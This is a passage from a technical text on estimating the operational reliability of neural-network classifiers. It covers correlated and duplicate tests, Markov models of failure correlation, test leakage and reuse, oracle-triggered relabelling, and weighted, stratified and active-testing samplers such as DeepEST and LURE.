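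If the tests are assumed independent, the one-sided 95% bound is 2.9%, and the version just meets the 3% limit. Replacing T with the effective sample size and scaling down the number of failures in proportion raises the Clopper–Pearson bound to about 3.8%, so the version no longer meets the limit.

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, avoids the formula and also works when groups differ in size. The team draws 50 days at random from its 50 with replacement, so some days appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each day's images together. It calculates the failure rate for that sample, then repeats the draw and the calculation 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the results is about 3.4%. Resampling single images would separate the foggy day's images and make the interval too narrow again.

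Neither method is precise with so few bad days. Without the foggy day, the estimate of ρ drops from 0.11 to 0.05. If no test fails, ρ can't be estimated, and every resample has a failure rate of zero. A safe fallback is to count each day as one test that fails if any of its 20 vehicles fails. A day is at least as likely to fail as any one of its vehicles, so an upper bound on the failure rate for days also holds for vehicles. Fifty days without a failure give a bound of 5.8%, whereas 1,000 independent passes would give 0.3%.

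The team could have avoided most of this by drawing 1,000 single images from the whole year's log. Foggy days would still cause failures, but each draw would be independent of the others. Some dependence would remain within the log because the year is a single sample of the weather. If it had little fog, drawing more images from it wouldn't help.

Evaluators of language models face the same problem when benchmark questions share a source text. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two remedies. Miller, in a report for Anthropic, adjusts the standard error for clusters, while the HiBayES method fits a hierarchical model that uses results from related groups of tasks to estimate each group. Zhao recommends recording conversation boundaries, the order of requests and group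 identifiers, because analysts can't correct for unrecorded groups.

### Duplicates

A deterministic network gives the same output for two copies of an image, so their test results have a correlation of 1. If a test set contains every image twice, its effective sample size is half its nominal size.

Comparing checksums finds exact copies. Finding resized or recompressed copies requires a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. To find near-duplicates such as two photographs of the same parked van, a team can use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then check the closest pairs by eye. Time stamps, number plates and patient numbers are often more dependable than any of these methods.

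The team should remove only the duplicates that don't reflect real use. If the camera software saved each image twice by mistake, the extra copies carry no information about use. But if the same bread van passes the station every morning, its repeated images reflect its actual share of the traffic. Deleting all but one of them would distort the operational profile, so the team should keep them and treat them as a cluster.

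### Nelson's allowance for dependent runs

Nelson meant his extension for testers who choose runs in a pattern, for instance by raising one input variable from run to run. In Farr's account of it, the selection probability p_ij is the chance that input E_i is selected on the jth run. The failure probability of that run is

P_j = Σ p_ij y_i,

and the probability of n runs without a failure is

R_n = (1 − P_1)(1 − P_2) … (1 − P_n).

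Suppose six vehicles pass the toll station by day, when the network fails on 1% of vehicles, and four pass at night, when it fails on 10%. The chance of charging all ten correctly is 0.99^6 × 0.90^4 = 0.618. Using the average reliability of 0.954 for every vehicle would give 0.624.

This formula handles a profile that changes over time, but not dependence between runs. Suppose a system submits every image twice to a network with a reliability of 0.96. The selection probabilities are the same in both runs, so P_1 = P_2 = 0.04 and the formula gives 0.96² = 0.922. But a deterministic network succeeds on both copies or fails on both, so the true probability of two successes is 0.96.

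The product would be correct if each P_j were the probability of failure given that all earlier runs had succeeded. In the example, P_2 would then be zero. But Farr defines p_ij without reference to earlier outcomes, and a tester who knew the conditional probabilities would already have a model of the dependence between runs.

The extension can't correct the interval either, which clustered failures make too narrow. If the runs are independent and only their failure probabilities differ, the variance of F is Σ P_j(1 − P_j), which is never larger than the binomial variance for the average failure probability. For 600 vehicles by day and 400 at night, the variance is 41.9 instead of 43.9. A changing profile on its own therefore makes the standard interval slightly too wide.

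### When one failure makes the next more likely

Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, model the dependence itself. Their companion article, *Failure correlation in software reliability models* (2000), calls independence perhaps the most stringent assumption in most software reliability models. In their model, the chance of failure depends only on the outcome of the previous run, which makes the sequence a Markov chain with two states. If a is the probability of failure after a success and b the probability of failure after a failure, the long-run failure probability is

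θ = a/(a + 1 − b),

and the correlation between successive outcomes is b − a. Independence is the special case a = b.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, fitted such chains to real test results. On Indent, one of the programs they studied, which formats C code, they ran 152 tests in the developers' order, and 27 failed. The probability of failure was 0.13 after a success and 0.41 after a failure, so the correlation between successive results was 0.28. Independent tests would have produced about 5 pairs of successive failures, but there were 11.

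The dependence came from the order of the tests. Developers tend to write tests for one feature next to each other, and one fault can make them all fail. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill ran the suite in 30 random orders, and every test had the same outcome each time, so no test was affecting the next by changing the program's internal state. In the shuffled suites, their statistical test no longer rejected independence.

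They report a failure probability of 0.180 from the Markov chain and 0.178 under independence. These differ only because their calculation for the chain leaves out the last two tests, both of which passed, and so gives 27/150 instead of 27/152. The difference therefore doesn't support their conclusion that assuming independence is optimistic for Indent.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi give a general warning that assuming independence is optimistic when failures cluster. This warning needs a similar qualification, because they compare the chain with independent runs that all have failure probability a. For Indent, that assumption gives an expected 7.7 runs between failures instead of 5.6. The Nelson estimate gives 5.6, because F/T also counts the failures that follow other failures.

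Dependence does change the uncertainty and the chance of a long run of successes. In a long sequence from such a chain, the design effect is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = b − a. For Indent that is 1.8, so the 152 tests give about as much information as 86 independent ones. The chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − θ)(1 − a)^9 = 0.23, compared with 0.14 for independent tests with the same θ, so assuming independence is pessimistic when estimating this chance.

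A test's outcome can depend on more than the one before it. For the C compiler GCC, with 2,424 tests, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill needed the last three outcomes. The failure probability was 4% after three successes and 68% after three failures. For one version of Space, a program from the aerospace industry, no Markov chain of up to third order fitted all 13,555 tests. The first 10,000 tests had been chosen at random, and their outcomes looked independent. Other researchers had added the remaining 3,555 to exercise particular parts of the code, and these produced long series of consecutive failures.

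### Allowing for doubt about independence

An assessor often has too little data to fit a chain, especially when no test has failed. Salako and Zhao (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to this situation by letting the assessor also state some doubt that the tests are independent. They use Klotz's two-state chain, which agrees with the one above.

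They find that tests without a failure can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the system. An invented prior shows how this can happen:

- with 90% probability, the system fails once in 10,000 demands and the tests are independent;
- with 9% probability, it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 demands and the tests are independent;
- with 1% probability, it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 demands and the tests are completely dependent, so that a system which passes the first test passes all of them.

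Confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 starts at 90% and rises to about 98% after 4,500 passes, as the second possibility becomes unlikely. It then falls to 92% after 20,000 passes and 82% after 30,000. This is because we would expect even a good system to fail about three times in 30,000 independent tests, whereas a run with no failures is unsurprising if the tests are completely dependent.

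Salako and Zhao also find cases where an assessor who sees some failures ends up more confident than one who sees none. In this example, a single failure among the 30,000 tests, with passes before and after it, would rule out complete dependence and raise confidence to nearly 100%. The prior in this example is extreme, and in other cases they find that each failure requires much more testing. They also identify conditions under which assuming independence does no harm. Evidence of independence should come from the way the tests were drawn, because a long record of passes can't provide it.

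### Tests that have influenced the model

Tests that are independent of each other can still give a biased estimate of reliability if they have influenced the model. The estimate is usually too high, and a larger test set doesn't remove the bias.

The simplest case is leakage, where test images, or images very similar to them, are also in the training data. Suppose a network's true failure probability is 4%, but 30% of the test images were in its training data and it has learned to classify all of those correctly. The measured failure probability will be about 0.7 × 4% = 2.8%.

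Leakage is easy to cause by accident. If a team splits video frames at random between training and testing, nearly every test frame will have a neighbour in the training set. The team should first assign each whole clip, patient or user to either training or testing. For the toll classifier, it is better to train on earlier months and test on later ones. Regular commuters will then appear in both sets, but they will also appear in future traffic, so excluding them would make the test too hard.

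Choosing a model by its test score also biases that score upward. Suppose 20 versions all have a reliability of 0.96 and the team runs each on 1,000 tests. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 0.972 on average. Versions of one network usually fail on many of the same images, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

The cleanest solution is to choose a version with one test set and estimate its reliability with another. If there is only one set, the team can divide the permitted 5% risk of error among the 20 versions. Claiming a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,989 tests without a failure instead of 2,995. This works only if all 20 versions existed before the team saw any results, because developers who use each score to design the next version have in effect tried many more than 20.

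Retraining on failed tests and then scoring on them again is worse. In the digit example, the network misread 8 of 200 images. A team could add those 8 to the training data and get 200 out of 200, even if the network had only memorised them. Testing on just the other 192 is no better, because the old version read all of them correctly. Developers can also spoil a test set without training on it. If they see from the tests that the network fails on white vans, and they collect more pictures of white vans for training, part of the new version's score comes from what they learned from the tests.

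Researchers once suspected that this kind of reuse had inflated scores on standard image collections, which many groups had used for years. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Guerriero cites their finding that accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points and lists overfitting, use of the test set during training, and unrepresentative data as possible causes.

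Recht and colleagues found that the models kept nearly the same ranking on the new images, which is hard to explain if the best ones had mainly adapted to the old tests. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the drop on ImageNet to a statistical bias in the replication. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by how readily people recognised the labelled object, but they had only a few judgements per image. Some images passed by luck, so the new set was harder than intended. Test reuse is still a risk, especially with a small private test set, but these results are better evidence that small differences in how images are collected can change accuracy considerably.

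### What to redo after a change

A new version of a system needs a new estimate but may not need new labels. A label describes the image, so the team can test the retrained network on old labelled images, provided that those images played no part in training or choosing it. Zhao separates changes to the system, to its use and to the way people judge it, because each invalidates a different part of the evidence.

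| Change | What the team can keep | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, new threshold or new image processing | The profile, and labelled images that did not influence the change | Run and judge all tests; audit any automatic oracle again |
| Different mix of known conditions | Failure rates within each stratum | Recalculate the weighted estimate and its interval |
| New camera, place or kind of input | Results for conditions that have not changed | Draw and label new images |
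| New definition of failure | The images and the network's outputs | Judge every output again |

Running both versions on the same images makes the comparison more precise, and Miller recommends these paired comparisons for language models. Suppose that version 3.2 of the toll classifier fails on 20 of 1,000 independent tests, and version 3.3 corrects 10 of those failures but adds 4 new ones. The failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. The standard error of this difference is 0.37 percentage points; it would have been 0.58 points if the team had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 images. The improvement is only 1.6 standard errors, so it could still be due to chance.

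### Combining monitoring with fresh labels

A change in use may go unnoticed, and labelling a large sample every week is expensive. The cycle in Guerriero's thesis therefore calls in people only when an automatic oracle reports a problem:

1. Developers train the network and measure its accuracy on a verification set before release.
2. The network goes into use, and the system records its inputs and outputs.
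3. The automatic oracle judges the outputs and estimates the accuracy.
4. If this estimate is more than 0.05 below the accuracy measured before release, people label a random sample.
5. The labelled images provide a new estimate and join the training and verification data for the next version.

He simulated eight cycles with MNIST digits, using ICOS as the oracle. The network began with 1,000 training images and 500 verification images, and each cycle brought 1,000 new images. From the fourth cycle on, he swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the incoming data, which made the network's old answers for those digits wrong.

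| Cycle | Accuracy before release | True accuracy in use | Oracle's estimate | Estimate from 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.824 | – |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.830 | 0.809 | – |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.818 | – |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.696 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| 5 | 0.872 | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.718 |
| 6 | 0.820 | 0.731 | 0.695 | 0.728 |
| 7 | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.741 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.839 | – |

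The oracle detected the drop in cycle 4 immediately, and retraining eventually restored the accuracy. The alarm in cycle 7 was false, because the network had already recovered. For cycle 8, Guerriero trained the network only on images from the last four cycles. People labelled 2,000 images in total, half as many as if they had checked 500 in every cycle.

In cycle 5, the retrained network scored 0.872 before release but only 0.744 in use, probably because the verification set still contained images from before the labels changed. Accuracy on a mixture of old and new data is not a Nelson estimate for current use. The last retrained version also went into use without a fresh human sample, because the oracle's estimate was high enough. Its true accuracy of 0.879 is known only because this was a simulation.

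Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, repeated the experiment five times with two oracles. They added a second trigger, an estimated accuracy below 0.80, and replaced simple random sampling with DeepEST, which samples likely failures more often and corrects for this in the estimate.

The cycle failed with SelfChecker, an oracle that relies on the network and its training data. True accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.70 in cycle 4, but SelfChecker's estimate stayed between 0.86 and 0.87, so it never triggered human labelling. The network's accuracy stayed at about 0.70 for the remaining five cycles. The other oracle, DNN-OS, also uses rules about which digits each input form can contain. It estimated 0.68 in cycle 4 and triggered labelling, and true accuracy reached 0.89 after three rounds of retraining.

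DNN-OS succeeded because its rules put 2 and 7 in different groups. The same rules put 6 and 8 together, and the thesis had already found that ICOS did badly when those two were swapped. Neither simulation of the cycle includes that swap, so both show the cycle working on a change that its rules were well suited to detect.

Labelling a small random sample in every cycle would help detect changes that the automatic oracle misses. With 100 labels per cycle, the standard error at an accuracy of 0.70 is about 0.046, so a fall from 0.86 to 0.70 would be more than three standard errors. Eight cycles would need 800 labels, compared with about 1,500 in the run with DNN-OS. The sample would be too small to retrain the network well, but it would show when to collect more labels.

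## Getting more from a small labelling budget

People who label a random sample for an accurate classifier spend most of their time confirming correct answers. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) worked with a small network that misreads 95 of 10,000 MNIST digits. A random sample of 200 digits contained 1.9 of these mistakes on average, so about 198 labels went to digits the network had read correctly. A random sample of 50 has a 62% chance of containing no mistakes.

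A team that has some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong can use more of its labels on those. With the same budget, it may then get a more precise estimate or find more failures for developers to study, though doing both at once is harder.

### Weighting by the selection probability

Suppose the digit reader has a log of 10,000 images and gives a confidence with each answer, which is the probability the network assigns to the label it chose. Its confidence is high for 9,000 images, of which it gets 1% wrong, and low for the other 1,000, of which it gets 31% wrong. That makes 90 + 310 = 400 failures, or 4% of the log, although the team doesn't know this yet.

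The team draws 200 tests, half from each group. On average it finds 1 failure among the 100 confident answers and 31 among the 100 doubtful ones. The plain Nelson estimate is 1 − 32/200 = 0.84. This is far too low because doubtful answers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the log.

To correct this, the team weights each failure by the inverse of its selection probability. If every draw picks image i with probability π_i, and y_i is 1 for a failure as before, the estimated failure probability is

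θ̂ = (1/T) Σ y_i/(Nπ_i),

where the sum runs over the T tests and N is now the size of the log. Simple random sampling has π_i = 1/N, so every failure counts as 1. Here a confident image has π_i = 0.5/9,000, so its failure counts as 1.8. A doubtful image has π_i = 0.5/1,000, and its failure counts as 0.2. The estimate is (1 × 1.8 + 31 × 0.2)/200 = 0.04, which is correct.

Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. It is unbiased because image i contributes y_i/(Nπ_i) with probability π_i, so π_i cancels and the expected value of each draw is Σ y_i/N, the failure rate of the whole log. If π_i is chosen badly, for example because confidence is a poor guide to failure, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as every image has some chance of being drawn. If the team never draws confident images, no weighting can account for the 90 failures among them.

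(The formula assumes that the same image can come up twice. For draws without replacement, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses the probability that an image ends up anywhere in the sample. The Hájek estimator also divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which adds a slight bias but often reduces the scatter.)

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

The half-and-half split was arbitrary. The table shows what other splits of the 200 tests would give on average.

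| Share of tests on low-confidence images | Failures found | Standard error of θ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (simple random sampling) | 8.0 | 0.0139 |
| 38% | 24.8 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 32.0 | 0.0102 |
| 77.5% | 48.5 | 0.0139 |
| 95% | 59.0 | 0.0286 |

The estimate is most precise at 38%, where the team draws each doubtful image about 5.6 times as often as each confident one. Doubtful images fail 31 times as often as confident ones, and 5.6 is roughly the square root of 31. In general, if p_i is the chance that image i fails, the variance is smallest when π_i is proportional to √p_i.

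Drawing images in proportion to p_i itself gives the 77.5% row. This finds six times as many failures as random sampling, but the standard error is exactly the same, because with π_i proportional to p_i the variance is θ(1 − θ)/T, the binomial formula for random sampling. Above 77.5%, the estimate is less precise than one from a random sample. At 95%, only ten of the tests are on confident images, and a single failure among them counts as 18 failures.

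### Dividing the tests among strata

A team can also fix the number of tests n_j in each stratum j and use the weighted estimator it already has for day and night traffic. For a given total number of tests, its variance is smallest when n_j is proportional to P_j√(p_j(1 − p_j)), where p_j is the failure probability in stratum j. This rule, called Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, assigns more tests to strata that are large or whose outcomes are hard to predict.

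At the toll station, the product is 0.6 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.060 for day and 0.4 × √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.120 for night, so night should get about two thirds of the tests.

| Day tests | Night tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.0122 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.0065 |
| 332 | 668 | 0.0057 |

Neyman allocation saves about 300 labels here, because a sample that matched the traffic would need about 1,300 tests to reach a standard error of 0.0057.

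The formula requires the failure rates that the team is trying to measure. If the team believed the daytime rate was 0.1% when it was actually 1%, it would run only 136 daytime tests, and the standard error would return to 0.0065. A pilot sample can provide rough estimates, but small pilots are often misleading. Fifty daytime tests have a 61% chance of showing no failures, and a team that took the rate to be zero would run no more daytime tests. Using (f_j + 1)/(n_j + 2) as the pilot estimate, or setting a minimum number of tests for every stratum, is safer.

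### Confidence-based stratified sampling

A neural network's confidence can replace the pilot. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, sort the unlabelled inputs by confidence and divide them into three strata. The most confident 80% get 20% of the tests, while the next 10% and the least confident 10% get 40% each. People label the tests, and the weighted estimator combines the results.

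Li and colleagues tried this on three LeNet networks with accuracies between 93% and 99% on MNIST. They used samples of 35 to 180 images and repeated each experiment 50 times. The variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times the variance under simple random sampling. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, the method needed between a fifth and two fifths as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same variance.

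They then trained three networks with the labels of two digits swapped, as Guerriero later did to test his oracles. These networks were often wrong with high confidence. The variance was now 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling, so a team using this method would have needed about three or four times as many labels for the same precision.

The size of this penalty follows from the strata. If confidence says nothing about failure, all three strata have the same failure rate, and the variance relative to random sampling is

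0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

Nearly all of it comes from the first stratum, where a fifth of the tests must represent four fifths of the inputs. The experiment changed the training labels, not the images, but the same arithmetic applies to any change that makes a network confidently wrong. If the toll operator fits a new camera and the network starts mistaking vans for cars with no drop in confidence, the failures move into the stratum with the fewest tests per vehicle.

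The team may not notice the loss of precision. Of 200 tests, 40 are on confident answers. If 2% of all confident answers are wrong, there is a 45% chance that all 40 tests pass. The estimate then leaves out 1.6 percentage points of failures. The standard error calculated from the sample also leaves out the confident answers, so the result looks both good and precise.

A sample of this kind is also weak evidence for a very low failure rate. If all 200 tests pass, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound on the failure rate for strata of unequal weight is ln(20) × 0.8/40, or 6%, compared with 1.5% for a random sample of 200 passes.

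### Cross-entropy sampling

Li and colleagues proposed a second method because confidence is least trustworthy in just the conditions that call for new tests. Cross-entropy sampling uses the outputs of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes its answer. The aim is a small sample whose neuron outputs are distributed like those of the whole log:

1. Divide the output range of each neuron into 20 sections, and count what share of the logged inputs falls into each.
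2. Draw 30 inputs at random as the first part of the sample.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five further inputs. Add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the log.
4. Repeat the third step until the budget is used up, then label the sample and calculate 1 − F/T.

The measure of closeness is the cross-entropy −Σ P(z) log Q(z), averaged over the neurons, where P(z) is the share of logged images in section z and Q(z) is the share of sampled images in that section. The calculation treats each neuron separately because hundreds of neurons with 20 sections each would have far more combinations of sections than there are images.

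The experiments covered the LeNet networks, two networks that predict a steering angle from a car's camera, and two large image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The variance was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of random sampling, so Li and colleagues say the method needs about half the labels. The method still reduced the variance on the swapped digits, where the ratio was between 0.38 and 0.50, and under real changes to the inputs, such as black patches and altered lighting in the driving images and reduced resolution on ImageNet. It saved the fewest labels, about 30%, on the most accurate LeNet.

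The method's theoretical weakness is that its final step uses no weights. Li and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but their argument requires the sample to match the log exactly, and the algorithm only picks the best of 300 groups. Each image's selection probability is unknown, so the estimate cannot be corrected for it. Guerriero and colleagues later found that the estimate for a CIFAR-100 network moved away from the true accuracy as the sample grew from 200 to 800 images, although adding labels should not make an estimate worse.

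### DeepEST

A sample that resembles the log has few failures if the log has few. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo designed DeepEST to find more of them and still estimate accuracy. It starts by giving every unlabelled input a score for how likely it is to fail. They tried four scores:

- low confidence;
- likelihood-based surprise, or LSA, which is high when the network's internal activity on the input is rare compared with its activity on the training data;
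- distance-based surprise, or DSA, which is high when this activity is far from that of training examples with the predicted label, and close to that of examples with other labels;
- a combination of confidence and DSA, which multiplies the confidence by one minus the scaled distance to get a probability that the answer is right.

Tests are drawn at random until the sample contains an input whose score passes a threshold, such as a confidence below 0.7. After that, each test has a probability of 0.8 of being a weighted draw, which favours inputs with suspicious scores, and a probability of 0.2 of being a random draw, so that some tests still go to inputs the score would overlook. The method is described as adaptive, although the weights depend only on the scores and not on whether earlier tests failed.

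The estimator treats each step as a separate estimate. If the test at step k has selection probability q_k and outcome y_k, then

z_k = (failures found earlier + y_k/q_k)/N.

The earlier failures are known, so each counts once. The new test stands for all the inputs not yet drawn, so the estimator divides its outcome by its selection probability. The estimated failure probability is the average of the z_k over all steps. Suppose testing has found 10 failures in a log of 10,000 images, and the next image had a selection probability of 0.001. If the network fails on that image, z_k = (10 + 1,000)/10,000 = 0.101. If it passes, z_k = 10/10,000 = 0.001.

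The five experiments used 200 tests and 30 repetitions. In the table, an error ratio above 1 means DeepEST had a larger mean squared error than random sampling.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Failures: random | Failures: confidence | Failures: combined | Error ratio: confidence | Error ratio: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
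| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Guerriero and colleagues overstate these results when they summarise them as 5 to 30 times more failures than existing methods find, with similar precision. With confidence as the score, DeepEST found 23 times as many failures as random sampling on MNIST, but only 2.8 times as many with CN12 and 2.3 times as many on CIFAR-100. It could not have done much better on CIFAR-100, where 200 failures in 200 tests would be only 3.5 times the random figure. The version that finds the most failures was also less precise than random sampling on all five networks. The combined score was far more precise on three of them, but it found many fewer failures.

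The two VGG16 networks show how misleading confidence affects the estimate. On CIFAR-100, the network is often wrong even when it is very confident. This happens without any shift in the inputs, since the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Images that the network gets wrong with high confidence usually enter the sample only through the 20% of draws made at random, so each of these failures counts up to five times as much as in a random sample. One such failure in 200 tests can raise the estimated failure probability by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points under random sampling.

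### Eight samplers compared

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared the earlier methods with five new ones. The experiments used nine classifiers (three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with accuracies from 57% to 95%) and two steering networks, with budgets of 50 to 800 tests. The table gives the average number of failures in 200 tests, with confidence as the score for samplers that use one.

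| Sampler | How it picks tests | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every input equally likely | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy | Matches neuron outputs in the log | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| GBS | Ten strata by score; next test from the stratum that should reduce the variance most | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| SSRS | Ten strata by score; Neyman allocation | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
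| SUPS | In proportion to the score | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| RHC-S | Splits the log into random groups; one test from each, in proportion to the score | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| 2-UPS | A stratum in proportion to its total score, then a random input from it | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | Mixture of weighted and random draws | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

DeepEST's advantage on MNIST shrank from a factor of 23 to 5.5, mainly because these networks were less accurate and random sampling found more failures.

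Guerriero and colleagues conclude that the samplers estimate accuracy with similar precision, except for DeepEST and 2-UPS, which do worse. When they ranked the samplers in 24 combinations of task, budget, score and error measure, SSRS was among the best three 22 times. Simple random sampling was among the best three 12 times, which surprised them. Cross-entropy sampling was never among the best three for classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it halves the number of labels needed.

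SUPS and RHC-S offered the best compromise between finding failures and estimating reliability precisely. On MNIST, they found four to five times as many failures as random sampling, with no clear loss of precision. This roughly matches the earlier calculation for sampling inputs in proportion to their chance of failure.

2-UPS usually produced reasonable estimates but occasionally produced very bad ones. The bad estimates were again caused by confident failures, which receive such large weights that a single one can dominate the result. This can make larger samples look worse than smaller ones. For some MNIST networks, 2-UPS had its smallest error with only 50 or 100 tests, presumably because those runs included no such failure.

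DeepSample left out DeepEST's combined score, which had given the most precise results in 2021. It also trained and tested each classifier on images from the same collection, so its rankings don't show which sampler would work best with a new camera or new lighting.

### A replication on models for code

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeats most of this comparison on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify source code. The models decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clones), whether code has a security hole, or which kinds of technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain) it contains. The replication includes 13 samplers, but not cross-entropy sampling, and again uses 200 tests and 30 repetitions.

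The table shows the median error in estimated accuracy when confidence is used as the score. KCenterHT, which is new here, picks strata that cover the whole range of scores evenly, then samples at random within each.

| Sampler | Clones | Technical debt | Security holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| KCenterHT | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| GBS | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
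| SUPS | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| SSRS | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| DeepEST | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| 2-UPS | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.069 |

The replication confirms that DeepEST and 2-UPS estimate accuracy poorly and that SUPS is about as precise as random sampling. DeepEST still found more failures than random sampling, but only 1.9 times as many for clones and 1.3 times as many for technical debt. Many of these models are wrong on a third or more of their inputs, so random sampling already finds many failures and DeepEST had less room to improve on it.

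SSRS was the best estimator in DeepSample, but here it did worse than random sampling when confidence was the score. It applies Neyman allocation using the spread of the scores, because the spread of the failures is unknown. A stratum in which the model is uniformly confident has hardly any spread in its scores, so it gets few tests, even if the model is often wrong there. With DSA as the score, SSRS beat random sampling on all three tasks, with errors of 0.019, 0.022 and 0.029.

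KCenterHT was more precise than random sampling in every task. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, it needed about 15% to 40% fewer labels for the same precision. Asgari and colleagues found that scores based on a model's internal activity were generally better for estimating accuracy, while confidence and similar scores were better for finding failures.

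In the replication, RHC-S had errors of 0.06 to 0.17, several times those of SUPS, and found about twice as many failures for clones. But sampling theory gives RHC-S a slightly smaller variance than SUPS for the same scores, and in DeepSample the two found almost the same number of failures. The replication's description of RHC-S also doesn't mention the random groups. The replication may therefore have tested a different sampler under the same name, so its result is not good evidence against the original.

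### Active testing of large models

Machine learning researchers developed similar methods, called active testing. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the correct label for each unlabelled input. Testers then sample inputs in proportion to the tested model's expected error, calculated as if the surrogate's predictions were correct. This makes them most likely to label inputs on which the two models disagree.

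Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new label. They instead give the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and then keep it fixed. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the model under test. Testers can draw inputs according to the surrogate's own uncertainty, so they don't have to run the large model on the whole pool.

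The estimate is a weighted average called LURE. If the mth of T draws had selection probability q among the remaining inputs, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − T)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

For a uniformly random draw, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When T is small compared with N, an input that was twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling has a weight of about one half, as in ordinary inverse-probability weighting. The extra terms correct for drawing without replacement.

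Active testing lowered the error of the estimate by a median of 32% for Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels. It also helped in most cases on MMLU, a harder set of exam questions, but not for the strongest model. These results are for log loss, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was. The same weights would work for a count of failures, but the error could fall by a different amount.

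Active testing did badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. When they removed the 136 reviews above a lower loss threshold, the problem disappeared. A mislabelled easy review looks like a confident mistake by the model, and it has a small selection probability and a large weight. A surrogate that shares the target's confident mistakes can't direct testers to them. The smaller surrogate worked well on the same task, and Gemma 3, a surrogate from another model family, was particularly useful on MMLU.

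An alternative called ASE uses the surrogate to fill in the missing labels for the whole pool, rather than only to guide sampling. With these low-compute surrogates, ASE was usually much less accurate, for the same reasons that an automatic oracle biases a Nelson estimate.

Later results are mixed. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) compares random sampling with a method it calls AT, presumably active testing. With 60 labels, AT had a smaller error than random sampling on ImageNet (0.042 against 0.049) but a larger one on CIFAR-100 (0.075 against 0.055). On CIFAR-100, AT's error barely changed when the number of labels rose to 80, while random sampling's error kept falling. This suggests that AT was biased, which a correctly weighted estimate should not be. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026)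 returns to stratified sampling, and compares an approximate Neyman allocation with uniform sampling and two versions of LURE at 100 labels.

### Choosing a sampler

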